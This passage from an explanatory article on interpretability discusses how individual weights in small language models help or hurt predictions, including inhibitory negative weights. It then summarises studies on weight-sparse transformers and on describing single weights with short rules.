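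The token "IN", as it appears in "ACETYLCHOLINE", is a real example. Its largest direct weight favors "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. But it is only about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights, so correcting it would improve predictions very little.

Across the model, removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, so a full account of even this tiny model would involve tens of millions of weights.

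Some negative weights were important. One feature fired strongly on line breaks in computer code and only weakly on some other whitespace, such as spaces. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but these were misleading because input through attention mostly canceled them. Its strongest negative weights, which came from whitespace tokens, were among its most effective and helpful weights. The surrounding code raised the feature's input by similar amounts at line breaks and at other whitespace, but because of the negative weights, the feature needed much more of this input to fire on the other whitespace. Here the context activates the feature and the current token inhibits it, which is the reverse of the invented "bank" neuron.

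A common shortcut misses this kind of inhibition because it assigns zero effect to any weight leading to an inactive feature, even a weight that made the feature inactive. The researchers instead recalculated the feature's activation without the weight. For the "bank" neuron in the money text, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Without the −3 from money, both would be 2, so the weight lowers the activation by 2, an effect the shortcut would count as zero.

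A negative weight therefore may or may not represent "not", and the same is true of the words Gibson lists as lowering a neuron's input. If removing the weight barely changes the model's predictions, it may be a by-product of superposition. If removing it makes predictions worse, the inhibition is useful, but it could still serve to separate similar tokens, as in the whitespace example, or to avoid covering the same case twice, as in absorption. Measuring helpfulness also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers don't expect the measurement to scale easily to the largest models.

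### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also train models with far fewer weights to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream. The circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. However, such models are very inefficient to train and, according to the paper, unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

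In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They removed one weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read the passages containing these tokens and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The researchers then restored the weight only where a rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it didn't.

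Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places reduces the increase to 0.0009, those places account for 10%. A weight passed if its best rule accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

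| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, but the figures are 15.0% and 9.6% under the strictest test. Changing which language model writes the rules also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

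Judged by its activations, one neuron in the sparse story model detects speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects. Of these, six positive weights matter at speech verbs such as "said" and "shouted". Three negative weights matter mainly at verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and another matters mainly at "would" and "could", though the rule for that weight did not pass the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the negative weights keep the neuron from firing on words whose representations overlap with those of speech verbs. The weights would then help separate speech verbs from other words, rather than indicate that "said" has lost its usual meaning.

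Another weight, in the Python model, comes closer to "you might expect this, but actually not". It makes a closing quotation mark less likely while the code is still inside a quoted string. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, below the 0.75 needed to pass, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that also used the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The weight would have seemed uninterpretable if Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had considered only keyword explanations. They caution that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.
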